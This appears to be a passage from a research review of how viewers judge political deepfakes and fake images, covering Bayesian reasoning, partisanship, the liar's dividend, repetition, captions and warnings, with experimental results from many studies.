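In a balanced set, half of the fakes are out of character and half of the real speeches are in character, so accuracy is 50%, however firmly the viewer relies on the record. If 80% of fakes were out of character and 90% of real speeches in character, the same viewer would reach 85%. If forgers learned to write in character and only 10% of fakes stood out, accuracy would fall back to 50%. Groh and colleagues measured how useful the words were in their set of speeches. Hameleers and colleagues measured how strongly viewers react to the words, which viewers can do even when the words don't help them tell real from fake.

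The clashes were also much milder than a Democratic Speaker attacking Democrats. When 84 people rated how well each transcript matched the politician's views, their ratings of the speeches meant to fit and those meant to clash differed by only about half a standard deviation.

In the second experiment, participants judged 60 videos. The genuine video they most often mistook for a fake showed Obama talking privately to the Russian president Dmitry Medvedev, unaware that the microphone was on. The deepfake they most often took for real showed Trump declaring his great respect for women, something he has often said himself. Two clips are weak evidence, but they are consistent with people distrusting surprising footage and accepting familiar sentiments.

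### What people notice when nobody asks

Groh and colleagues' fifth experiment resembles the Pelosi study most closely. They asked 200 people only what came to mind after each clip, and three of the researchers judged whether the answers showed suspicion. Participants voiced suspicion about 32.4% of the deepfake videos with sound and 6% of the genuine ones, 13.0% of the fabricated audio clips and 8.6% of the genuine ones, and 7.3% of the fabricated transcripts and 4.8% of the genuine ones.

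When participants in the second experiment had to choose between "real" and "fake", they caught 72% of the deepfakes with synthetic voices and wrongly accused 14% of the genuine presidential videos. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.66 and a bias towards "real" of 0.25. The fifth experiment used the same presidential clips but didn't ask whether they were real. There, d′ was about 1.10 and the bias about 1.0, so people told the videos apart less well and were far less ready to suggest that one might be fake. Part of the drop may come from the method, since people can have doubts without writing them down. Still, about two thirds of the deepfake videos drew no comment on whether they were real, which is consistent with truth-default theory.

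Seeing an obvious deepfake, in which a man's face and glasses changed shape, made participants more suspicious but not more discerning. They then voiced suspicion more often, by 7.4 percentage points for fakes and 6.3 points for genuine clips. But when Groh and colleagues fabricated 16 of 20 speeches without telling participants, people answered "fake" slightly less often than when only four were fabricated.

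The two research teams' results still differ on whether the words or the footage matter more in making viewers suspicious. The same fabricated words aroused suspicion in 7.3% of cases as text and in 32.4% as video, so picture and sound accounted for most of the suspicion in these experiments. Among the Pelosi videos, changing the words raised doubt from 11.1% to 39.2%. The two results fit together if an odd message prompts viewers to look for flaws and they then find them in the video, whereas a transcript gives them nothing more to check. This would also explain why complaints about manipulation rose with the implausible fakes, but nobody has yet tested it by varying the message and the quality of the footage separately.

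### A doctor who speaks against vaccination

A 2026 study in *NeuroImage* seems to show people ignoring a speaker's record altogether. According to HSE University in Russia, Eliana Monahhova and colleagues played AI-generated recordings to 61 people, half of whom supported COVID-19 vaccination and half opposed it. The voices were those of a doctor known for supporting vaccination and a popular actress known for opposing it. At some point, each voice said the opposite of that person's public position.

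The researchers recorded the listeners' brain activity with scalp electrodes, looking for the N400, a response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a person meets a word or image that does not fit what came before. It appeared when the doctor spoke against vaccination but was much weaker or absent when the actress spoke in favour. Yet listeners on both sides of the vaccination debate rated the doctor's statements as more persuasive and trustworthy than the actress's, and were more willing to share them.

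The listeners registered the doctor's contradiction within half a second and still trusted the doctor more. This is consistent with the Pelosi results, because the researchers report ratings of trust and persuasiveness, not judgements of whether the recording was genuine. A listener who hears a doctor reverse a position can decide that the recording is forged, that the doctor is being dishonest, or that the doctor has changed their mind for good reason. The last explanation is more plausible for an expert than for a party leader, since new evidence is a respectable reason to revise medical advice. Pelosi's viewers decided either that the recording was forged or that she was being dishonest.

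The doctor and the actress also differ in far more than authority. The doctor scored higher overall, but contradicting a known position may still have lowered the doctor's score.

Solomon and colleagues' survey of 261 people has a similar measurement problem. Some participants saw deepfakes in which Biden delivered Obama's "Yes We Can" speech and Trump delivered Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Ratings of "perceived authenticity" did not differ significantly among these deepfakes, speeches written by ChatGPT and real campaign speeches. But the scale measures impressions of the politician, such as whether viewers could trust what he was sharing and felt that he understood ordinary people, rather than whether they thought the video was real. Viewers can find a politician inauthentic in a genuine video, as many of Pelosi's critics did, or convincing in a forged one.

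### One politician, on video, in 2022

The strongest evidence that a person's record matters comes from the Pelosi experiment, but its results may not apply to everyone. Pelosi had been in national politics for decades, and most Americans had a general idea of her views. Hameleers and colleagues ask whether people would be as quick to doubt a lesser-known politician, or one whose positions shift. Both should be easier to fake, because viewers have less to compare the words with. Although a private person's acquaintances may know them very well, strangers have nothing to judge by and are likely to remain in the truth default.

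The participants were also fairly old, with an average age of 52.5. In Groh and colleagues' fifth experiment, people in their thirties voiced suspicion about 43% of the deepfakes and people aged 60 and over about 20%, though the groups were small. A younger audience might have doubted the Pelosi videos more.

The technology has improved since July 2022, but Hameleers and colleagues expect implausible messages to arouse suspicion however good the videos become. However, if suspicious viewers look for flaws to confirm their doubts, better videos will give them fewer to find, and some may decide that the politician really did say it. Accuracy on audio fell from 81% with voice actors to 65% with synthetic voices, which suggests that such clues can disappear quickly, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

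All of these experiments tested speech. A still picture, such as the toast at the White House, shows conduct without words, so viewers must judge it against the person's habits, friends and appointments. A picture of a politician embracing a sworn enemy should arouse suspicion, just as a speech praising one should. But the picture is easier to explain innocently, because the embrace may have been a joke, a ceremony or a moment caught at a misleading angle.

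## Party loyalty, dislike and the readiness to believe

Supporters and opponents of a politician often disagree about whether the same video is real. The cause may be what they want to be true, or only what they expect, since opponents usually also expect worse of the politician.

### Two explanations for the same answers

Suppose a fake video shows a senator taking a bribe. After watching it, an opponent of the senator is 54% confident that it is real, and a supporter is 23% confident. Under Bayes' rule, they could have reached these levels of confidence in at least two ways.

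| Account | Viewer | Confidence before | Likelihood ratio the viewer applies | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different expectations | Opponent | 50% | 1.17 | 54% |
| Different expectations | Supporter | 20% | 1.17 | 23% |
| Different wishes | Opponent | 35% | 2.17 | 54% |
| Different wishes | Supporter | 35% | 0.54 | 23% |

If the viewers differ only in their expectations, both give the video the same small weight. If they differ only in their wishes, they start with the same expectations, but the opponent treats the video as evidence of the bribe and the supporter treats it as evidence of forgery. A researcher who records only the final answers can't tell whether expectations or wishes explain the difference.

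Asking viewers for their confidence beforehand would answer the question in this example, but real cases are harder. Little and Nunnari (2025) explain in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that researchers who know what someone believed before and after still need to know how much the evidence should have counted. Nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for a detail such as a slightly stiff jaw. Wishes may also have shaped the starting belief. Someone who is sure the senator is corrupt because they enjoy thinking so will respond to a new video much like someone who became sure by reading court records.

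Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two common designs for detecting political motives. In outcome switching, participants read about identical methods that lead to a conclusion their party either likes or dislikes. In party cues, they read identical information endorsed by either their own party or the other. Researchers take any difference in judgement as a sign of motive. But random assignment isolates the effect of motive only if it changes nothing else that could affect the judgement, a condition statisticians call excludability, and these designs often violate it.

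A deepfake study has the same problem if it attributes a racist remark to a Democrat for half the viewers and to a Republican for the other half. The swap changes both whether viewers want the video to be real and how likely they think that is. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* points out that most earlier studies did not randomise the motive itself.

### Separating wishes from expectations

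One solution is to choose evidence that should leave an unbiased person's opinion of its source unchanged. For *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) asked people political questions with numerical answers and found each person's median estimate, the figure they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. A source that might be truthful or false then told them that their figure was too high or too low. Given the person's own beliefs, truthful and false sources are equally likely to send either message, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and an unbiased person should trust the source as much as before.

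Thaler's participants tended to trust messages that suited their politics on immigration, crime, gun laws and four other topics. This is good evidence that what people want to be true affects their political judgement, though the participants judged statements without pictures.

Little and Nunnari used a different property of Bayes' rule, that the order of the evidence should not affect the final belief. They chose American ballot propositions with supporters and opponents in both parties. Participants learned which party's politicians backed a proposition either before or after they read reasons for and against it. Motivated readers who already know their party's side should dismiss the opposing reasons, so an endorsement should have a larger effect when it comes first. An endorsement from the reader's own party moved voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable reason did,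 but its effect was no larger when it came first.

In a second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among participants who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those arguing against. Among participants who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning in politics is less common than people believe and arises mainly when people are arguing. For deepfakes, this suggests that a politician's name on a video may matter less than whether the viewer is arguing about that politician at the time.

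An experiment on deepfakes could combine these ideas. Researchers would choose a politician the viewers had never heard of, mention no party, and randomly assign each viewer to argue for or against removing the politician from office. Everyone would watch the same deepfake of a bribe. The two groups would have the same expectations on average, so any gap in belief would come from what their role made them want to believe. If half the viewers learned their role only after watching, a smaller gap among them would suggest that this wish had changed how the others looked at the video.

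The main deepfake experiments did not assign wishes at random in this way.

### A staged scandal about Elizabeth Warren

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) reports two experiments. The first found that deepfakes of public officials deceive people no more than headlines or audio do. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, 5,724 Americans took part in autumn 2020.

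In the first experiment, participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. For some, the feed also included a deepfake video of an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a senator who had been one of the candidates. To make the deepfakes, the researchers filmed a professional Warren impersonator in a kitchen and altered the footage. They based the scripts on Warren's campaign videos and on things other Democrats had said when they thought a microphone was off, so that the remarks would sound plausible. Other participants got the same scandal as an audio clip, a headline or a skit that openly showed the impersonator. The rest saw a real attack advertisement or nothing about Warren.

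The video deceived 42% of viewers, the audio 44% and the text 42%. Nieman Lab, quoting an earlier draft of the study, gives 47%, 48% and 43%, counting people as deceived if they were more confident that the clip was real than that it was not. In the draft, even the skit deceived 30%. If a headline persuades about as many people as a video, most of the credibility comes from the story, and this story fitted what many Americans already thought of Warren or of politicians in general.

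Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the scandal, and people who scored high on a measure of sexism were more likely to believe it than those who scored low. Within each group, it made little difference whether the scandal came as video, audio or text. Lucas sees this as motivated reasoning, in which people doubt a scandal that reflects badly on their own party, whatever the evidence. But Republicans probably also expected worse of Warren, and the experiment did not vary what people wanted to believe separately from what they expected.

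### Sorting real clips from fakes

The same people then watched eight news videos and judged which were deepfakes. In the draft, they judged 55% of them correctly. Only 21% identified the hardest clip as fake, a short deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan in a presidential debate. The easiest was a deepfake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation before the election, which 89% identified.

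These two clips support the idea that viewers are less likely to detect a fake when its message is routine, but the comparison is imperfect because the deepfakes also differed in setting, style and quality. Viewers could reject the resignation clip from outside knowledge, since a president's resignation would have been front-page news. The clip does suggest a limit to wishful belief, since many Democrats would have been glad to see Trump go and the great majority of viewers still called it fake.

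Party made a large difference to how people judged genuine videos. The first two rows of the table come from Washington University's account and the last from the earlier draft.

| Genuine video | Democrats who judged it real | Republicans who judged it real |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama overheard hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president | 20% | 50% |
| Trump urging caution about COVID-19 | 58% | 81% |
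| Trump getting the name of Apple's chief executive wrong | 87% | 51% |

Democrats were the most likely to reject the Obama video in this study, even though Obama is a Democrat. The video is the open-microphone recording that participants in Groh and colleagues' study mistook for a fake more often than any other genuine clip.

Different expectations could produce gaps this large without any wishful thinking. If the shares in the table are treated as viewers' confidence, the odds that the Obama video was real were 1 to 1 for Republicans and 1 to 4 for Democrats. Two unbiased viewers who gave the evidence in the video the same weight would differ that much if their odds before watching also differed by a factor of four. Either dislike or expectation could also explain the responses to the COVID-19 clip, because Democrats both disliked Trump and had heard him play down the disease.

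Party did not predict errors on the deepfakes in this task. Barari and colleagues infer that loyalty leads people to discredit real videos rather than to believe false ones. Recognition could also explain this pattern. A Republican might have remembered the Obama recording from conservative media, but nobody could have remembered a deepfake that the researchers had just made. Barari and colleagues note that both left- and right-leaning outlets had covered the real events, which should have helped everyone recognize them, but partisans may still have more often seen the clips that embarrass the other side.

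The choice of deepfakes could also have hidden a party gap. If nearly everyone accepts a dull remark about taxes and nearly everyone rejects a resignation, the two parties cannot differ much on either. Belief in the Warren scandal fell between these extremes, and Republicans believed that fake more often than Democrats did. The Pelosi experiment found no significant effect of party, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one.

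Nieman Lab adds that some viewers may have judged whether a clip was fair rather than whether it was real. A Democrat who called Trump's COVID-19 speech fake may have meant that it misrepresented his record, and a Trump supporter may have objected to how critics used his slip about Apple. If so, these judgments explain part of the party gap. Asking "Did this person really say these words?" would remove some of the ambiguity.

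### Believing the fake and defending the politician

Loyal viewers can also believe a fake and excuse what it shows. On 15 March 2024, an Israeli news presenter posted a recording in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to discuss an attack on civilians and tell soldiers to occupy their homes. The Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports found it was AI-generated. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) analysed 106 of the most-liked replies and found that 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% expressed trust.

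Signs of AI made up only 10.3% of the reasons that Mohamed counted in the distrustful replies. Distrust of the person who posted the recording made up 37%, errors of fact in the post 19.2%, and support for al-Burhan or the army 15.1%. In another 16.4%, the writer accepted the recording but disputed the story told about it. One such writer reasoned that the buildings were near military sites and that the army might as well use them.

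Mohamed concludes that motivated reasoning and cues about the source drove these judgements more than any skill at spotting AI. This is plausible for those who said they backed the army, but less certain for the rest, because an unbiased reader would also doubt a recording that came from a source with a known slant and had a false claim in its caption. Mohamed counted a reply as distrustful if it rejected either the recording or the caption, and warns that comments are an uncertain guide to what people believe. The most-liked replies also tend to come from people with strong views.

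A Dutch experiment had a similar outcome. In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2020), Dobber, Metoui and colleagues showed 278 people either a genuine clip of a leading politician from the Christian Democratic party CDA or a deepfake in which he joked, "But, as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it." Participants then rated him on a seven-point scale. Past CDA voters rated him almost the same after the deepfake (4.89) as after the genuine clip (4.95), while other participants rated him lower after the deepfake (4.12) than after the genuine clip (4.54).

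Dobber and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning protected the politician among his own voters. But the two groups' drops, 0.06 and 0.42 points, differ by 0.36, with a standard error of about 0.28 calculated from the published figures, so chance could easily produce the difference. The sample included only 60 CDA voters, and they may sincerely have found the joke less offensive.

Only twelve participants wrote that the deepfake had probably been manipulated, so the politician's voters seem mostly to have believed that he made the joke and thought no less of him for it. The rating scale measured whether they forgave him, not whether they believed the video.

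Dobber and colleagues also tested whether a deepfake does more harm when the forger aims it at the people it will upset most, a practice called microtargeting. Christians as a whole did not rate the politician significantly lower after the joke. Among CDA voters who prayed at least weekly, the 14 who saw the deepfake rated him 4.72 and the 10 who saw the genuine clip rated him 5.43. The published p-value of 0.04 is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.08. The researchers chose this subgroup of 24 people after the broader comparison showed no significant effect, so the result is weak evidence that a targeted deepfake can overcome party loyalty.

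Deepfake labels work especially well on viewers who dislike the speaker, according to *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), so dislike does not always make people keep believing a fake.

### Analytic thinkers

People differ in how readily they question their first impression, whatever their party. Appel and Prietzel measured this with a seven-question cognitive reflection test in three studies for *The detection of political deepfakes* (2022). In the first, 199 Germans watched a deepfake of Boris Johnson, then Britain's Conservative prime minister, endorsing his Labour rival Jeremy Corbyn. Participants wrote down what they had thought while watching, without any hint that the video might be fake, and 82 of them (41%) voiced suspicion. Of these, 30 cited the content, 21 cited technical flaws and 20 cited both. Each extra correct answer on the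 reflection test multiplied the odds of suspicion by 1.23, so someone who got all seven right had about four times the odds of someone who got none. Each extra point of interest in politics, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds by 1.49. Together the two traits explained only about 7% of the variation between people.

In the second study, 233 people judged the Johnson video and a well-known deepfake of Obama. Analytic thinkers were again better at recognising the Johnson fake, mainly because they noticed that its content was implausible. They were no better at noticing technical flaws or at recognising the Obama fake. In the third study, 445 people read an invented news story that explained the Johnson video as a leak from a time when his Brexit talks were going badly. Analytic thinkers rated the story slightly less accurate than others did, and adding the video made no difference.

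These German participants had no vote in Britain and probably little loyalty to either party, so their doubts about Johnson more likely came from what they expected of him than from what they wanted to believe. If analytic thinking works mainly by drawing attention to implausible content, it should help least with a fake that fits the person's record. None of these studies compared such a fake with an implausible one of the same person.

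*Bayesian or biased?*, another paper by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), reports that analytic thinkers came closer than less analytic thinkers to changing their political beliefs as an unbiased user of Bayes' rule would. This is evidence against the idea that analytic thinkers use their ability to defend what they already want to believe.

In Barari and colleagues' sorting task, people who scored higher on cognitive reflection, political knowledge and digital literacy did better. The politically knowledgeable averaged 60% correct. But in the Warren experiment, where the scandal was one item in a feed, politically knowledgeable people were deceived as often as everyone else. Levine's truth-default theory would predict this, because it implies that knowledge helps only once something prompts people to use it.

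### When politicians call genuine footage fake

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron pointed out in 2019 that deepfakes also help people caught on genuine recordings, who can claim that the evidence is fake. They called this benefit the liar's dividend.

An unbiased viewer should give such a denial some weight. Suppose that politicians always deny fakes, and also deny half of the genuine recordings that embarrass them. A denial is then twice as likely if the recording is fake, and a viewer who put the chance of forgery at 20% should raise it to 33%. But if politicians learn that denial works and start denying every embarrassing recording, a denial is equally likely whether the recording is fake or genuine, and viewers can learn nothing from it.

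*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) summarises several studies in which false claims of forgery raised public support for the politician who made them. Support rose across the political spectrum, not only among existing supporters. Participants read or watched something embarrassing that one of four former politicians had said, followed by an invented response from the politician or none at all. When the evidence was a written report, claiming that it was disinformation won more support than either silence or an apology. Politicians gained support both by saying that misinformation is everywhere and by accusing their opponents of a smear.

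Against video, the first of these claims worked no better than saying nothing, and there was only some evidence that the second worked. Schiff and colleagues think people find it harder to believe that a genuine video is fake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel object in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* that half of the videos were somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made them harder to discredit.

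In early 2024, 182 people in Germany each watched a genuine clip of an American state politician, either a Texas Republican or a Connecticut Democrat, slurring their words. Participants had to imagine seeing the clip on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. The study used two scales from 1 to 7, and 4 on the second means "undecided".

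| Average rating | After the deepfake claim | After the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, Texas Republican | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, Connecticut Democrat | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video manipulated, Texas Republican | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Video manipulated, Connecticut Democrat | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The false claim made people more likely to think the genuine video was manipulated, and it made both politicians look like better leaders than an apology did. Few Germans have any loyalty to politicians in Texas or Connecticut, so a liar's dividend does not require motivated supporters.

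But believing the claim accounted for only about a sixth of the advantage in leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points). Most of the rest may have arisen because the apology admitted the scandal and so lowered the ratings. The two sets of video experiments may therefore agree, since Schiff and colleagues compared denial with silence and found little benefit, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology and found a large one. An experiment testing all three responses to the same video would show whether denial helps the politician or the apology hurts.

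As synthetic video improves, a denial should become about as effective against video as against a written report, because a video that could easily be fake adds little to the report. Schiff and colleagues wrote in May 2024 that denials were "currently" less believable against video than against text.

A person's reputation can also lead people to reject their claim that a recording is fake. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him and two others was AI-generated, although it was authentic. Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked replies to his post and found that 91.4% rejected his statement and 1.9% accepted it. About a third of the reasons given were that AI could not yet have produced such a recording, with its inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. Other commenters cited his past, including one who wrote that his true nature had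 been known for a long time, so the recording hardly mattered. Those who relied on his past were right about the recording, but the same reasoning would have led them to accept a well-made fake of him.

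## How repetition, captions and warnings create expectations

The commenters who disbelieved Mubarak Ardol relied on a reputation he had built over years. But viewers can also form an expectation within minutes, by scrolling past the same image earlier, reading the headline above it, or seeing a warning that fakes are everywhere.

### Seeing the same image twice

People take in clear print more easily than faint print, and a familiar sentence more easily than a new one. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and people tend to treat it as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, explain that people learn to do this because ease and truth often go together in ordinary life.

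Researchers usually test the effect of repetition by showing people a list of true and false statements, then asking them to judge the truth of a second list that mixes some of those statements with new ones. People rate the repeated statements as truer by about half a standard deviation on average, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*. The gap is much larger when researchers don't tell participants how many of the statements are false, information that social media users also lack. Hassan and Barber repeated trivia statements up to 27 times and found that belief kept rising, though the second encounter added the most.

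Repetition can be evidence. If several news agencies publish their own photographs of a banquet, the banquet probably happened. But someone who sees the same post five times has no more reason to believe it than after the first time, unless people share genuine pictures more often than fakes.

In *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) tested whether repetition also makes pictures more credible. The study was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected data and they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Participants saw genuine and AI-made images and later rated the credibility of a mix of old and new ones. They rated the repeated images as more credible, whether genuine or AI-made. The effect held across categories of image and varied little from one image to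 the next. Repetition therefore seems to make people more inclined to believe an image without helping them tell real from fake.

Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?* found that repetition had a stronger effect on participants who generally rated images as less credible, and suggests that cautious people may rely more on repetition. A simpler explanation is that people who already rate most images highly have little room to go higher.

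The largest study involving known people is a survey of 8,070 participants in eight countries, *Social Media News Use Amplifies the Illusory Truth Effects of Viral Deepfakes* (Ahmed, Bee and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw a viral deepfake claiming that Kim Kardashian manipulates people online for money. Those who had come across it before were more likely to believe the claim, according to NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe it* (2025). Times Higher Education's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe it* reports the same pattern for deepfakes of Mark Zuckerberg, Vladimir Putin and Tom Cruise.

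The researchers did not decide who had seen the videos before, so repetition may not be the cause. People who already thought badly of Kardashian may have been more likely to come across the clip, and people who believed the claim may have wrongly remembered seeing it.

In an experiment that did control exposure, Hameleers and colleagues showed Americans a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the Capitol rioters. Seeing it twice did not make it more believable, according to Petrova (2026) in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. Yet repetition can raise belief in claims that contradict people's views. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, a single earlier exposure made climate-sceptical claims seem truer to people who accept climate science, and the increase was about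 as large as for claims they agreed with.

The difference may come from how easily people can check a claim. Most readers can't test a claim about the climate from memory, so they can judge it only by how easy it is to process, but most Americans knew enough about Pelosi to find the speech absurd. If that is the reason, repetition should help a fake that fits people's beliefs, which nothing in memory contradicts, more than an out-of-character one, though nobody has yet compared the two.

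### Photographs that prove nothing

A picture can also make the words beside it more believable. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) studied photographs related to a claim that give no evidence for it. They took the word "truthiness" from the comedian Stephen Colbert, who used it for truth that comes from the gut.

In two experiments, 92 students in New Zealand and 48 in Canada saw the names of celebrities, half of them with a photograph of the person at work. Some students judged the claim "This famous person is alive" for every name, and the others judged "This famous person is dead". They were told to answer within about three seconds. The photographs made students more inclined to answer "true" to either claim. A picture of a politician at a podium can't be evidence for both claims, so the students were not drawing a sensible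 conclusion from it.

Newman and colleagues think a photograph helps people imagine that a claim is true, and that people mistake what they imagine for evidence. Their third experiment, with 54 students, supports this explanation because short descriptions such as "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium" increased belief in the claims about as much as photographs did. The effect therefore does not depend on special trust in photographs. In a fourth experiment, with 70 students, photographs made difficult trivia claims seem truer but had little effect on easy ones.

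The celebrity experiments suggest that photographs have less effect on claims about people viewers know. Photographs clearly made participants more likely to answer "true" for unfamiliar names, but for familiar names the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. However, the difference between the two groups of names was statistically significant only in the Canadian experiment. The "familiar" celebrities were also only moderately well known, so a photograph may add even less to a claim about someone like Donald Trump that viewers can check from memory.

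Many captions make claims that viewers can't check this way, even about famous people. The caption on the toast picture implied that the guests were enjoying themselves while others struggled to afford food. A real photograph of the toast could not have shown whether the guests cared about food prices, but it would have made their indifference easier to imagine.

It is less clear that ease of processing itself explains these effects. Newman and colleagues could not separate it from the tendency to read a photograph as support for the claim. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) asked 365 Americans how easy it was to process a video of an unknown presenter explaining how viruses work. Each viewer saw either the original or a version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. When both were synthetic, credibility fell from 6.18 to 5.64 on a seven-point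 scale, but viewers found the video no harder to process. They may have noticed something odd and grown suspicious without any loss of ease. The measure was crude, though, because viewers reported ease on a single slider and mostly pushed it to one end or the other.

### Pictures made to fit a headline

Someone with a false story can now use an image generator to make a picture of the event, instead of illustrating it with an unrelated photograph, as they usually had to before. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, examined how much the quality of such a picture matters. They took 20 photograph-like images from an online forum for Midjourney pictures and wrote a false headline to suit each, then added 20 true headlines with real photographs.

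The 212 American participants first rated how realistic and how surprising each image was, and how much evidence it gave for its headline. They then saw each image and headline again and rated their belief in the headline from 0 to 10. For false headlines, each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief, and each extra point of evidence with 0.29 points more. The image's surprise rating made no difference.

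This suggests that a picture showing the event makes a headline more believable than a loosely related picture does. It does not prove that better images cause more belief, because the researchers did not vary the realism of a given picture, and trusting participants may have rated everything highly.

Guo and colleagues also asked a separate group of 150 people to rate their belief in the headlines without rating the images first.

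| Average belief, 0 to 10 | Without rating the images first | After rating the images |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines with AI images | 4.41 | 4.14 |
| True headlines with real photographs | 4.78 | 4.81 |

People who had looked closely at the images believed the false headlines slightly less and the true ones just as much. The gap in belief between true and false headlines widened from 0.37 to 0.67 points, so close inspection improved their judgment a little rather than just making them suspicious. They had also already seen every image once. Grinfeld and colleagues' results suggest this should have made the images more credible, so the benefit may be larger than it looks.

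But the benefit is about a quarter of a point on an eleven-point scale, and some of it could come from differences between the two separate samples the researchers compared. The ratings also covered three things at once. Asking how much a picture proves may have helped more than asking how real it looks, and if so, the advice to search for odd hands would leave out the useful part.

A plain correction had a much larger effect. After participants learned which headlines were false, their belief in those headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and the realism of the image no longer predicted their belief. They gave these lower ratings directly after the correction, under instructions to use it.

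The headlines were about animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena. Guo and colleagues avoided politics and health so that existing attitudes would not interfere. This makes the result easier to interpret, but it leaves out people's reputations, which matter in a deepfake. Close inspection and analytic thinking would probably help least with a plausible fake of a known person.

### Expecting fakes everywhere

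Viewers can also expect too many fakes. In *Too beautiful to be fake*, Makowski, Te and colleagues showed 145 people 109 photographs of real strangers' faces for half a second each and asked them to rate features such as attractiveness. The researchers then falsely told them that about half of the images were AI-generated and showed them all again. Participants judged 44% of the faces fake, often with high confidence, though the share varied widely between individuals, from 12% to 64% for most.

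The result is more reasonable than it sounds, because someone who trusts the researchers starts by assuming a 50% chance that each face is fake, and seeing a stranger's face for half a second gives them little reason to change that estimate. Makowski and colleagues considered whether participants were balancing their answers to match the half they had been told were fake. They doubt it, because people were no more likely to answer "fake" late in the session than early. But the study had no comparison group without the cover story, so it cannot show how many faces people would have doubted anyway.

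The 44% is probably too high for famous people. In Kramer and colleagues' celebrity experiment, participants doubted genuine photographs of the most familiar faces about half as often as those of the least familiar. Makowski and colleagues found no link between familiarity and judging a face real, but they asked only whether a stranger's face resembled someone the participant knew, and few faces did.

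Some people doubt an unaltered video even without a warning. In Wegmann and colleagues' last experiment, 14% of the people who watched the unaltered video thought it had been digitally altered, and another 39% were unsure. Asking them whether it had been altered may have raised the idea.

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested general deepfake warnings shown with political videos. Some participants saw a message above the clip warning that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. The message did not say that the clip itself was fake.

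In one experiment, 1,396 Americans watched either a real recording or a deepfake of an actor playing an invented politician, who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. On a seven-point scale, a warning about deepfakes raised viewers' belief that the clip was a deepfake by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, so the warning made people more suspicious without measurably improving their ability to tell the two apart. Groh and colleagues found a similar result after showing people an obvious deepfake.

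The second experiment used a genuine clip of a real politician. In a 2002 debate, while running for governor of Massachusetts, the Republican Mitt Romney said he would protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Ternovski and colleagues showed the clip to 1,925 people who knew that Romney was a Republican. The table compares their answers on whether the clip was a deepfake with the answers of people who saw the deepfake of the invented politician.

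| Clip | Warning | Said it was a deepfake | Undecided | Said it was not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented politician, deepfake | No | 24.2% | 32.1% | 43.7% |
| Invented politician, deepfake | Yes | 35.4% | 38.9% | 25.7% |
| Romney, genuine | No | 24.2% | 45.9% | 29.9% |
| Romney, genuine | Yes | 34.6% | 40.6% | 24.8% |

Even without a warning, fewer than a third of viewers said that the Romney clip was not a deepfake. The warning also changed what viewers believed about Romney, reducing the share who said he had ever supported women's access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points. A warning that makes viewers dismiss a genuine clip can therefore also distort their judgment of the next one.

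Of the experiments on warnings, the Romney experiment comes closest to the case of a known person, but it has gaps. For ethical reasons the researchers made no deepfake of Romney, so they could not measure whether the warning would help people catch one. They chose a clip that clashed with his party's position, and the warning might have done less harm to an ordinary Republican speech. The warning appeared directly above the clip, so viewers could reasonably have taken it as a hint about that clip. A news report read days earlier would probably have a weaker effect, though years of such reports might have a stronger one.

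The kind of warning may matter too. In Hameleers and colleagues' experiment with the Capitol riot deepfake, some participants first read tips on how to question news sources and spot fabricated stories online. Petrova reports that the tips had almost no measurable effect.

Bayes' rule shows why a general warning is poorly suited to fakes that match what a viewer already believes. Suppose a warning lowers the viewer's odds that an image is real by the same factor for every image, and that the image itself gives no clue to whether it is real.

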